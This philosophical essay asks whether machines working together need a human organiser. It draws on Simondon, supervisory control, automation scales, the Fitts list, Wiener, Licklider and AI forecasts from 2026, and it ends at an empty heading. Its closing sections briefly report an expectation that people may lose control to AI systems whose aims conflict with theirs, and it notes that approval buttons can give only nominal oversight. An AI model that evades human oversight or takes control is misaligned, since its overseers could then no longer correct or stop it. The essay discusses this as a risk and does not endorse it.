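# Do Interconnected Machines Always Need a Human Organiser? The Assumption of Human-in-the-Loop Control

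## What the claim says and the roles it gives to people

In 1958 the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon wrote that machines working together presuppose a human as their "permanent organizer" and the "living interpreter" among them. Engineers, regulators and AI companies make a similar assumption today when they ask for a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in what an automatic system does, usually by approving an action before the system carries it out. The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight as a main safeguard. Many AI agents (AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps without instructions for each one) stop to ask their users for permission as they work (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026).

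Simondon's organiser and the human in the loop have less in common than they seem to. Simondon sought a way of living among machines, which Lindberg (2019), in *Being with technique–technique as being-with*, calls "being-with-the-machines". Simondon contrasted his organiser with an overseer who stands above machines as if above slaves. A rule that requires a human in the loop gives that person a role quite close to the overseer's. We therefore need to specify the human's job before we can say whether machines need a human.

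### Where the person stands in the loop

The loop is a feedback loop, and a thermostat is the usual example. Someone sets it to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the air temperature, and the thermostat switches on the heating if the reading is below 20. As the air warms, the readings rise, and the thermostat switches the heating off once they pass 20. Because each action affects the next measurement, the system corrects for an open window or a cold night that nobody planned for. A heater on a timer has no such loop. It runs from six to eight whatever the temperature, which engineers call open-loop control.

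No person acts inside the thermostat's loop, but a person chose the 20 degrees, and a person will have to notice if the sensor sticks. Much of the disagreement about whether machines need people is over how much those two roles matter.

Suppose a shop uses software to handle refunds, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The software reads the message, looks up the order and works out that the shop owes £40. With a **human in the loop**, the software prepares the payment but sends it only if a clerk reads the case and approves it. With a **human on the loop**, the software pays at once while a clerk monitors the payments. The clerk can suspend the system if, for example, forty refunds for the same lamp go to one address. With the **human out of the loop**, the software pays and nobody is watching, so the shop may not find out about the forty refunds until it does its accounts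 at the end of the month, or may never find out.

The software could be identical in all three arrangements. One way to tell them apart is by what happens if the clerk falls asleep. Refunds stop if the clerk is in the loop, but if the clerk is on the loop they continue, mistakes included, so the clerk's silence counts as consent. The out-of-the-loop arrangement has no clerk.

People use these terms more loosely than that. In *A design space for automated material handling vehicles*, operators are "in the loop" when they drive a vehicle by hand and "on the loop" when they monitor a whole fleet remotely. Mitchell and colleagues also count people who label data or give feedback as humans in the loop. They trace the phrase's broad use to three histories. In aviation, the human in the loop is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises a consequential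 action. In machine learning, the human supplies corrections and labels that engineers use to train the model further.

A programmer who clicks "allow" when a coding agent asks to delete a file may be training the system, preventing a mistake and taking responsibility for the action all at once. But a person's input can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A correction that arrives a week late is still good training data, but it is too late to prevent the mistake. An officer can authorise a strike, and so take responsibility for it, without being able to tell whether the computer has picked the right target. The narrow sense of "human in the loop", in which the system cannot finish an action until a person acts or approves, is the most useful because it settles what happens when nobody responds.

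### Supervisory control

Engineers studied people who watch over automatic systems long before AI agents existed, under the name supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define the term strictly in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop. One or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and effectors (the motors, valves or arms that act on the world). The name comes from an analogy with office life, where a boss gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. A very simple case in the report is a lift operator who sees a late passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

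In the late 1970s, T. L. Brooks was developing a remote manipulator system called SUPERMAN at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). To teach the arm to take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed it on the nut and pressed buttons that recorded the position, the strength of the grip and a half-turn. After the half-turn, the arm pulled by a fixed amount and measured the resistance. If the force was above a set limit, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm let go and went back for another half-turn. Otherwise the nut was free and the program ended. The arm ran this cycle without help, but the operator could interrupt it at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop.

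What is left for the person in such an arrangement? The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five tasks, which Sheridan and Hennessy explain roughly as follows:

1. **Plan:** decide what the computer should do, including any subgoals, and when to shut it down.
2. **Teach** (their report has "instruct"): program the plan into the computer.
3. **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments, such as moving a set point.
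4. **Intervene:** break into the automatic loop to start a different task, deal with an emergency or make repairs.
5. **Learn:** draw on experience to plan better next time.

These tasks run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a cycle with little or no delay. An intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and learning feeds into planning only over long periods. The list of tasks varies slightly between publications. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, adds a sixth task between monitoring and intervening, which is detecting that the machine has failed or finished. Listing this separately from monitoring is useful because a person can watch a screen for hours without noticing that anything is wrong. In *Human control of AI systems*, intervening also includes the ordinary case of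 taking over because the machine has reached its goal.

Under this list, different people can do the five tasks, and machines can do some of them. The refund clerk monitors and intervenes, but somebody else wrote the refund policy and a third person configured the software. By 1984, engineers had already automated some of the most urgent interventions in nuclear power plants. Sheridan and Hennessy write that electronics trigger the emergency measures for the most extreme faults, such as injecting coolant at high pressure, and the human supervisor follows up. People manage the less threatening failures themselves.

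Supervisory control also allows one person to direct many computers. In Sheridan's scheme, the supervisor works through an upper computer to direct the lower ones, which run the individual tasks. But the supervisor then "cannot simultaneously be aware of all events", as Sheridan and Hennessy put it, and depends on the computer to pick out what deserves attention.

### A scale of automation and its critics

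*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out a ten-level scale of how much of a decision has passed to the machine. Engineers still use the scale. The most quoted wording comes from a later version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces in adapted form. At level 1, "the computer offers no assistance" and the human takes every decision and action. At level 5, the computer suggests one course of action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 10, it "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human".

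The levels in between divide control more finely than the three loop arrangements do. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. At level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if someone asks, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides to. For the refund clerk, the big change comes between levels 5 and 6, because level 6 is the first at which payments go through while the clerk is asleep.

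The scale remains influential, but critics dislike its assumption that each step up in automation is a step down in human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" for this reason, and puts automation and human control on separate axes, with the aim of scoring high on both. The refund software could do this by deciding every case alone while running under a spending cap that the shop sets, keeping a full log and letting a clerk reverse any payment. That seems right for refunds, but it depends heavily on their being reversible. The same arrangement would give people much less control over an action that nobody can undo.

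Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea differently, by splitting a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. Refund software with a human in the loop automates the analysis almost completely and leaves the choice to the clerk.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object that a single ladder of autonomy for AI agents mixes up what a system can do with what its owners allow it to do. A model that reasons well may have no permission to act, while a weak model may hold broad credentials. They propose assessing separately how much authority someone has delegated to the system, how long its goals and permissions last, and how directly its actions affect the world. This improves on the ten levels because people grant delegated authority and can withdraw it,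 and it doesn't grow by itself as the machine becomes more capable.

### Four roles that different parties can fill

The scale is also limited for this question because it refers throughout to "the human", as if there were only one. Zhu and Cai distinguish the delegator, who sets the objective and grants legitimate authority, from the operator, who approves, monitors or takes over on the delegator's behalf. They also distinguish the people the system affects, who may be neither. Simondon's organiser and interpreter are different jobs again. Together, these distinctions give four roles. An imaginary automated warehouse with a fleet of driverless forklifts shows how different parties can fill them.

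| Role | The job | Who might do it in the warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organiser | Divides the work, connects the machines and rearranges them when conditions change | Fleet software that assigns pallets to vehicles |
| Interpreter | Translates between machines, or says what their results mean | A program that converts customer orders into vehicle commands; an analyst who explains to managers why deliveries ran late |
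| Supervisor | Watches the running system and steps in when it goes wrong | A technician employed by the forklift maker, in a control room in another city |
| Authority | Sets the system's aims, can stop it and answers for what it does | The company that runs the warehouse, through its site manager |

Suppose a pipe bursts one night and floods an aisle. The fleet software reroutes the forklifts. The technician sees three of them stall at the edge of the water and shuts them down. The site manager has to decide whether to miss the morning's deliveries or call people in to move the pallets by hand, and will be held responsible if someone slips. A packer who works among the forklifts has none of the four roles, though a forklift could injure them.

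In an older warehouse one foreman might have done all four jobs, which is probably why it feels natural to speak of "the human" without saying which job is meant. Once the jobs are separated, evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. The fleet software's success as an organiser doesn't show that it should set the warehouse's aims, nor does the site manager's authority mean that forklifts need a person to coordinate them. A person may also hold a role only on paper. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof that anyone has effective control.

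### Now, always, or as a matter of right

"Machines need a human" can also mean that today's machines fail without one, that any machines would, or that a human ought to be there even if the machines would work without one. Writers on automation, including the engineers who founded the field, easily shift between these meanings.

Sheridan and Hennessy report the belief, current in 1984, that for most complex processes a human supervisor handled non-routine situations far better than any computer-based optimal controller. They attribute this partly to engineers' inability to write down the criteria and equations for such situations. This is a claim about the state of the art, and better methods could overturn it. But the same report concludes that supervisory control systems "can never be completely closed", because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. The word "never" makes this a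 claim about all such systems. It is unclear whether "must" means that the system would not work otherwise or that designers should not shut the supervisor out.

The shift from one meaning to another is even clearer in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), an essay from about 1985 that a journal later reprinted. Sheridan expected the human supervisor to be left with planning, setting goals and teaching the machine. But AI researchers were already trying to encroach on the planning, and Sheridan thought that perhaps the only remaining human role would be to decide what is good and what is not. Sheridan knew of no one who claimed that a computer could do that. The essay is decent evidence of what engineers believed in the mid-1980s, but it is a weak argument that no computer ever could, or ever should, make that decision.

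Different evidence bears on each meaning. If a set of machines divides its own work and repairs itself with nobody present, that set does not need a human organiser, and the claim that every set needs one is false. Failures of present machines support the claim that present machines need an organiser, but only weakly support the claim that all machines do. Neither kind of result settles whether machines ought to have a human organiser. A country can, for example, require a judge to sign every prison sentence even if software would have chosen the same sentence.

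Three positions grow out of these meanings:

- The human is technically indispensable, since machines cannot go on working together unless a person organises them and interprets between them.
- The human role is temporary, and people fill gaps that better machines will close.
- People must keep authority over machines whether or not the machines need them.

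## The case that machines need a permanent human organiser

Simondon described the human as a permanent organiser in reply to people who expected machines to manage without one. He made the argument in the introduction to *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, which appeared in French in 1958 and in Ninian Mellamphy's English translation in 1980. His targets were the "idolators of the machine", who believed that a machine is better the more automatic it is and expected that enough automation would eventually link all machines into one. Simondon thought they were wrong on both points.

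### Closed machines and open ones

Simondon considers automation a rather low grade of technical achievement. To make a machine run by itself, an engineer has to fix its behaviour in advance and give up many other things it could have done. A musical box plays its tune without help, but it can't play a different one or slow down for a singer. Simondon calls a machine like this closed. A factory may have good economic reasons to want a closed machine, but that doesn't make the machine technically advanced.

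A more advanced machine has a margin of indeterminacy, meaning that its design lets outside information determine part of its behaviour. Simondon's main example is the computer of the 1950s. Its switches allowed a very large number of circuits, which a program narrowed down, so the same machine could extract cube roots or translate a simple text with a small vocabulary. Simondon calls such machines open. Even a thermostat is slightly open, because the room temperature determines when the heating comes on.

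Openness also lets machines work together, because a machine that responds to outside information can respond to another machine's output. Two musical boxes started at the same moment, by contrast, will slowly drift out of time, and neither can correct for the other. So a technical ensemble, Simondon's term for a set of machines that work together, depends on their margins of indeterminacy. Making each machine more rigidly automatic would leave them less able to work together. This part of the argument still holds, and it doesn't yet involve people.

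According to Simondon, machines in an ensemble exchange information through a human who interprets and coordinates, because the machines' margins, the freedom each has to vary its operation, have to suit one another. He acknowledges that some machines exchange information directly. For example, one electronic oscillator can send out regular pulses that keep another in step. The second oscillator needs some freedom to change its rhythm, or the pulses will have no effect, but with too much it will also follow interference. Simondon argues that a person still has to regulate this margin.

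The reply changes the human's job from carrying information between the machines to tuning them, perhaps only once, before they start. Machines can now do much of this tuning too. When someone connects two modern network cards with a cable, the cards exchange lists of the speeds they support and adopt the fastest one they share. People wrote the standard that governs the exchange, but nobody adjusts the margin of any particular pair.

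### Why an ensemble doesn't hold itself together

Simondon uses the idea of an **associated milieu** to explain why a set of machines needs a human organiser when the parts of a good machine support one another without help. An associated milieu is the surroundings that a machine's own operation creates and depends on. One of his examples is the Guimbal turbine, which sits with its generator inside a water pipe. The water turns the turbine and carries away the generator's heat. Engineers could make the generator small enough to fit in the pipe only because the water would cool it there, and the water can cool it only because it is in the pipe. Simondon compares this kind of object to a vault, which is stable only once it is complete.

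An ensemble has no associated milieu of its own. In a workshop, the furnace's heat doesn't help the lathe and may make it less accurate. Somebody has to place the two machines far enough apart and decide that castings go from one to the other. On Simondon's account, human coordination does for the workshop roughly what the water does for the turbine.

A second premise is that machines and people remember differently. A tape recorder stores and replays a cough as exactly as a song. A listener forgets most of the song's details but can recognise the tune in another key or invent a notation for it. Simondon argues more generally that machines preserve the forms people give them, while new codes come from people, even when the machine is an open one.

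*On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* returns to the human role near its end, in a passage that Crevoisier and Widmaier (2023) reprint for a training course in *Formation sur Gilbert Simondon (1re journée)*. Simondon writes that people who merely carry tools compete with machines, which can carry tools too. He holds that people's real nature is to invent technical objects and solve problems of compatibility between machines, and that they make machines compatible more than they govern them.

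### The conductor and the overseer

Simondon compares the organiser to the conductor of an orchestra. A conductor can direct the players only because, like them, he can interpret the piece. He sets the tempo, but what he hears from the players affects his decisions. Through him, each player's interpretation also affects the others. In the same way, Simondon says, the human is "among the machines that work with him".

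The overseer of slaves stands outside the group and cares mainly about obedience. Simondon connects this picture to a contradiction in modern culture. People treat machines as merely useful matter, but they also imagine them as robots with hostile intentions, so they try to prevent a revolt by keeping them in servitude. Simondon thinks the robot is a myth and the threat the overseer guards against doesn't exist. The overseer also understands too little about the machines. In another extract reprinted by Crevoisier and Widmaier, a worker knows what goes into a machine and what comes out, but not what happens inside. Giving orders doesn't provide that knowledge if it only means starting a sequence that somebody else prepared. A programmer who clicks "allow" on a coding agent's request without reading it is in much the same position.

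Simondon's best candidate for the conductor is an "organization engineer", a kind of sociologist or psychologist of machines. He rules out the worker tied to a single machine, whose habits dull any awareness of how it works, and the owner, who sees mostly costs and results. Someone with scientific knowledge doesn't qualify either if they see the machine only as an application of some law. Elsewhere in the book, Simondon compares understanding machines to understanding foreigners. We stop stereotyping foreigners when we watch them deal with one another and not only with us, and he thinks we should watch machines the same way.

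The orchestra comparison supports Simondon less than it seems to, because some orchestras have no conductor. Persimfans played without one in Moscow in the 1920s, and the Orpheus Chamber Orchestra in New York has done so since 1972. Simondon could answer that every member of Orpheus is an interpreter, so the group has many conductors. That seems right, but then the comparison supports the need for a human only if machines can't interpret one another as the players do, which is the point in dispute.

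### Where the coordinator becomes human

The premises about closed machines, open machines and the associated milieu show at most that an ensemble needs coordination. They don't require the coordinator to be alive. The fleet software in the automated warehouse coordinates the forklifts, and so would an AI orchestrator, a program that assigns work to other AI agents.

Only Simondon's claim about invention implies that the coordinator must be human. He writes that building a system whose parts will sustain one another takes an "inventive function of anticipation", because someone has to foresee an arrangement that doesn't yet exist. He finds this function neither in nature nor in technical objects "already constituted", and calls it a work of life. Taken literally, "already constituted" refers only to the machines that existed in 1958, so later machines might have this function. But the word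 "life" suggests that Simondon didn't mean to limit his claim to those machines.

*Life and Technology* (Barthélémy, 2015) gives the stronger reading. For Simondon, a living being never finishes coming into existence, because it keeps remaking itself for as long as it lives. A machine resembles a living being in some ways but isn't identical to one, and it can function only because a living being made it. This explains why Simondon asked for a *living* interpreter, but it is a weak basis for a *permanent* one, since a clock keeps time after its maker dies. Human origins imply permanent human involvement only if ensembles keep running into problems that require new invention. That may well be true of a factory that changes its products every year, but it is doubtful for one that has made the same bolt for decades.

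Part of Simondon's own first chapter counts against this view. Some greenhouse flowers bred for extra petals can no longer produce seed, and they survive only while someone controls the heat and water and propagates them by grafting. Simondon calls these flowers artificial because, for him, a thing is artificial to the extent that people must intervene to keep it going. Machines tend to become less artificial as they develop. An early machine needs a laboratory or workshop around it, but a mature one can do without. Its relations with other objects, natural or technical, come to regulate it and maintain the conditions it needs to work. If a machine can stop needing its workshop, it's hard to see why an ensemble could never stop needing its organiser.

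Simondon partly answers this at the end of the chapter. He argues that machines only tend towards the self-sufficiency that living things have from the start, and that physical causes wouldn't move them towards it unless a living being had thought out a goal. But supplying a goal is exercising authority, and someone can set a goal and leave all the organising to others. His answer therefore gives people a lasting role, but not the organising role he set out to defend.

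"Permanent" may also be too strong for what Simondon meant. It could mean that a person must always be on duty, or only that people can never withdraw for good. The oscillators fit the weaker meaning, because the person who tunes them can then leave, while the orchestra fits the stronger one, because the conductor must stay throughout the performance.

### Critics of Simondon's human being

The best-known criticisms of Simondon concern his view of human beings. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler argued that Simondon assumes humanity went through a magical stage before technology. Stiegler preferred the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan's view that humans were technical from the beginning. If Stiegler is right, Simondon was too optimistic in treating people's estrangement from machines as a temporary condition that good technicians could end.

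Barthélémy replied that the book is a "genetic eidetics", roughly an analysis of how the basic forms of culture arise from one another, and that Stiegler had mistaken it for a history of culture. On this reading, the magical stage needn't have a date in prehistory. This is a fair defence of the 1958 book, but it works less well for Simondon's thought as a whole, because a later lecture course on the psychology and sociology of technology treats technology and the sacred historically.

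Other critics point to the same gap with different examples. The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois noted that Simondon gives little help with technologies that alter human beings, such as gene therapy. The last chapter of Hottois's *Simondon et la philosophie de la culture technique* begins with the human being as an object of technology. Muriel Combes objected that Simondon overlooks techniques that need no tools, such as the ascetic or shamanic practices by which people work on themselves.

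These criticisms weaken the premise about new codes more than they may seem to. If language, notation and training make people what they are, an engineer's new code comes from the engineer together with many inherited techniques, some of which now run on computers, rather than from a purely human power outside the machines. This doesn't show that machines could manage without the engineer, but it makes the boundary between humans and machines, on which Simondon's last step depends, much less sharp.

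*Introduction to Simondon*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, makes the political objection that Simondon wanted to reform culture through technical education but took for granted the position of power from which someone would carry out the reform. It adds that he trusted political institutions to be neutral. His account of the organiser has a similar problem, because he doesn't say who appoints the person who organises the machines.

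### Does AI change the argument?

Simondon revised his account of machines after 1958. *Entretien sur la mécanologie* (Simondon and Le Moyne, 2009), an interview recorded in 1968, extends his 1958 book and corrects it on some points, according to the editors. Jamil Alioui, who has studied why Simondon's work seems to ignore computers, treats the 1958 writings as a transitional stage in a larger project.

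The most relevant revision, discussed in Vilalta's *Máquinas transindividuais* (2025), distinguishes three degrees of automatism. Clockwork follows a fixed mechanical program. An automatic pilot uses feedback to correct its course. The most advanced machines can search and learn, and so find better solutions to the problems people set them. Simondon's example is a teaching computer that adapts its pace and questions to the pupil. He also described information machines that change their own structures and programs as they run. Such machines are difficult to reconcile with the view that new codes come only from people, unless a program must do more to count as "new" than be one that nobody wrote.

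Vilalta argues that generative AI goes further than earlier machines, which fitted into larger systems because people made them compatible. Generative AI incorporates the relations among machines and people into how it works. Differences between devices used to obstruct automation and now serve as material for learning, although engineers still have to connect the programs. Vilalta adds that these systems draw their intelligence from human society, whose language and behaviour supply the training data. People would then remain indispensable as a source of data, but they could fill that role without organising the machines, or even being alive when the machines run.

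*O diálogo entre inteligência artificial e filosofia* (Veiga, 2026) also applies the idea of the ensemble to generative AI and concludes that human beings are moving away from it. Veiga starts from a 2023 study of GPT-4 in which researchers described a model that seemed to reason and plan, though they could not explain how it did so. Simondon's organiser was supposed to understand how the machines work internally. People who can't explain the abilities of a system they test may be able to direct it, but they don't meet Simondon's standard for an interpreter.

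Some people who read Simondon today don't think a stronger machine should take over the organiser's place. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) uses the myth of the robot to criticise talk of AI as separate and autonomous, when people design, produce and use it. This is a useful correction to some descriptions of AI, but it doesn't settle whether a person has to coordinate the machines. A system can depend on people for its design and electricity without anyone directing its work.

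Iapaolo, Aires and Rella (2026), in *AI after Simondon*, report on a June 2025 conference panel at which the question was still open. Ludovico Rella asked whether the shift to AI agents marks a passage from one mode of existence to another. Tyler Reigeluth proposed thinking in terms of maintaining AI systems instead of mastering them, and participants challenged the idea that anyone can govern AI from a position of "sovereign oversight". Two historical papers gave reason for caution, since Simondon developed these ideas in response to particular machines and disputes of the mid-twentieth century. AI agents therefore don't refute a claim about the machines of 1958, and that claim can't show that agents need a human organiser, even if it described those machines well.

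### The engineers' version

Engineers reached a similar view of the human role through more practical work. In 1951 a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts published *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report on how to divide the work of air traffic control. It included a list of what people and machines each do better, now known as the Fitts list. Fitts's group rated machines higher on speed and force, routine repetition, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deductive reasoning and calculation, and doing many things at once. They rated people higher on six other abilities, including noticing faint signals and exercising judgement. The natural way to use the list is to assign each task to whichever does it better.

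The original wording of the Fitts list explicitly compares people with the machines of its day. This makes it easier to test than Simondon's claim, since anyone can repeat the comparison later. But it does not support the idea that machines will permanently need a human organiser. An engineer who gives people a task because machines are bad at it has a reason to take the task away once machines improve.

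In *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* (1963), the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued that designers who rely on comparing people with machines will keep finding reasons to remove the human. To compare the two at a task, an engineer must describe what the person does in terms that would also fit a machine, and once that description is good enough, someone can usually build a machine to match it. Jordan concluded that people and machines are complementary rather than comparable, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the reverse. Designers, in Jordan's view, should ask how the two can do a task together.

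Jordan's claim that people and machines are complementary is close to Simondon's remark that people compete with machines only when they act as carriers of tools, and it has a similar weakness. It depends on machines being inflexible, which was a reasonable description in 1963 but doesn't fit an AI agent well. People and AI may still complement each other, for example because they make different mistakes. But that has to be shown for each kind of work, and two different AI systems might complement each other just as well.

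Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked the practice of using lists to divide tasks between people and machines in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), whose title abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that automating part of a job changes the work that remains and creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people who do it. A pilot with a flight computer spends less time steering and more time programming and monitoring the computer, and can make mistakes that weren't possible before. Dekker and Woods think designers should spend less effort on dividing tasks and more on how people and machines work together.

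This is a persuasive criticism of the Fitts list, and it explains why a system may need people for jobs that didn't exist until someone automated it. It is weaker as an argument that people are indispensable, since most of the new jobs exist because a person is still part of the system. For example, removing the pilots from a cockpit also removes their job of keeping track of what the flight computer is doing, although someone on the ground may still have to do it.

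How much of the human side of the list survives? Here are its six entries, with a rough judgement on each.

| Ability credited to people in 1951 | Who has the advantage in 2026? |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Machines, with the right sensor |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Machines in many defined tasks, such as transcribing speech; less clear in unfamiliar scenes |
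| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Machines in volume and usually in recall |
| Reasoning inductively, from cases to general rules | No general human advantage; machine learning is largely this |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People in much physical work; contested in software |
| Exercising judgement | Depends on what "judgement" means |

Improvisation matters most to the case for a human organiser, because much of the organiser's job is rearranging machines when conditions change. A coding agent can already improvise in the ordinary sense: it can read an unfamiliar error message, try a repair, and try something else if that fails. A plumber in a flooded cellar with the wrong spare part would probably still do better than a robot, but this is a limitation of present machines, and it lies as much in handling things as in organising them.

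Judgement is harder to assess because the word can mean either skill at choosing well when the rules don't settle the matter, which machines can have in varying degrees, or the authority to choose, as in "a matter for the judge". A designer in 1951 had little need to separate the two, because no machine could plausibly have had either. Today an air traffic controller may have the authority to choose between two landing sequences but be worse at choosing than the software.

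## The case that the human role is temporary

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that a machine made by people need not remain subject to them. He gave two separate reasons. Machines that learn can go beyond what their designers know, and by 1960 one could already beat its own programmer at checkers (draughts), a game that takes judgement. People may also be too slow or too badly informed to correct a machine, even one that has learned nothing. Wiener was answering the popular belief that nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put into it, from which many people inferred that they could interfere with a machine or change its policy at any time.

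### Learning machines and late corrections

The simplest game-playing programs of the time scored each legal move with a fixed formula that weighted factors such as captured pieces and freedom of movement, then played the move with the highest score. A learning program also stopped from time to time to review its earlier games. It looked for the weights that best separated its wins from its losses and draws, and played on with those. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs were markedly better at checkers than the people who had written them. They were still clumsy in the endgame, because most of them used the same strategy at every stage, and they couldn't consider a factor missing from their list. But no programmer had supplied the new weights, and people who played against the programs found them original.

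This counts against Simondon's view that new codes come only from people. The evidence was modest in 1960, because a person had still chosen the factors, but a modern neural network also learns many of the factors from its training data.

Correction can come too late even when a machine doesn't learn. Suppose an engineer programs a bottle factory for maximum output. The owner, Wiener writes, may go bankrupt over a huge stock of unsalable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory ran as programmed, and anybody could have switched it off, but nobody knew in time that they should. Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but patients can't stand because they no longer sense the position of their limbs. Even a person who has the information may be unable to act fast enough, like a driver who sees a wall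 and understands the danger but can't stop in time.

Wiener wrote that our understanding of machines should develop at the same pace as their performance, and that if a machine acts too fast for us to interfere, "we had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one we really want. He did not conclude that people are dispensable. His article undermines the belief that people will always be able to control what they build, but it gives them more reason to try. It is also more about supervising machines than organising them, and an owner who can't stop the bottle factory in time may still be the only one who can connect its machines.

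Wiener described what he expected for the organiser's kind of work in a passage on chess. A player has to think about tactics, then strategy, then the general considerations behind the strategy, then how much of the past is still relevant to those considerations. Each level draws on a longer record of games. Machines had mastered the lowest level and were starting on the next, and Wiener saw no definite limit to how far up engineers could take them. He thought the brain would stay ahead at some level "for a long time at least", though that level might keep moving upwards. He left open whether there is a top level. If there is, the human role ends when machines master it; otherwise people keep a permanent role whose content keeps changing.

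Wiener was more worried about where this would lead than Simondon, who considered the rebellious robot a myth. He also compared machines to slaves, but his example was the clever Greek slave who managed a less intelligent Roman master, and he thought "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

### A long interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), published two months before Wiener's article, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider put the idea of a temporary human role more directly. He hoped for a partnership as close as that between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would calculate, plot and test the hypotheses against data.

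Licklider contrasted this partnership with some of the large control systems of the day, which designers had meant to be fully automatic. The operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. Such a job is no more secure than the tasks that the Fitts list left to people.

The evidence for the partnership was slight. In 1957 Licklider tried to record how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he spent several hours on calculations to put the results of six speech-intelligibility experiments into the same form, and then a few seconds seeing what they showed. He admitted that the sample was inadequate. In any case, his record supports giving the clerical work to machines, but offers little evidence about who should choose the experiments.

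Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, after a "fairly long interim" of working with people. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines wouldn't do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. Based on that estimate, Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", which would put the end of the interim between 1975 and 2465.

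The range is so wide that he could hardly be wrong. Licklider also gave little argument for the end point. He mentioned some promising programs, including one that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and said it seemed worth conceding the distant future to avoid an argument with artificial intelligence enthusiasts. Still, the extent of his concession is striking. He expected people to supply goals and motivation "at least in the early years", so he didn't treat even these as permanently human roles.

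### Two forecasts from November 2026

Recent forecasts are much narrower. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel thinks automated research would then speed up progress so much that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

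Part of Patel's evidence comes from inside AI companies. After three months inside Anthropic, the evaluation group METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to its use of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% six months earlier. The rest of Patel's evidence comes from mathematics, where AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does, because an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method makes its models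 smarter or cheaper to train.

Patel may well be right about AI research, but Ord's objection matters for the organiser's job. A task is well scoped when somebody has already decided what to do and how to tell whether it worked. Licklider made nearly the same distinction when he wrote that the computers of 1960 solved "preformulated problems". The figure for work that Claude leads is more relevant here than the prize problem, because leading a project presumably involves deciding some of what to do next.

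In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel replied to a reader who uses AI at work every day and said nothing of the kind was happening there. Patel agreed that the models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. The forecast for 2030 therefore depends on automated research removing that weakness quickly.

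Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an explosive burst of progress produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts that chance above 50%. They disagree about a feedback loop in which better AI makes better use of a fixed stock of computer chips, and so produces still better AI. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to be confident that this loop would run for long.

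Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are dates for different things, since full automation seems to require more than matching the best experts. Both fall well within Licklider's range. The Air Force group's estimate of 1980 shows that informed people can be wrong by decades, but the claim that the human role is temporary depends on machines eventually becoming able to do the organiser's work, not on when they do. If AI comes to match the best experts in every field, it will match those who design production lines and manage fleets of vehicles, so it will be able to organise other machines.

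If the human role ends, people may not have given it up willingly. Kokotajlo expects that, unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to AI systems whose aims conflict with theirs. The role would then be temporary because people had lost it, even though they might still badly need it.

### Can a machine organise itself?

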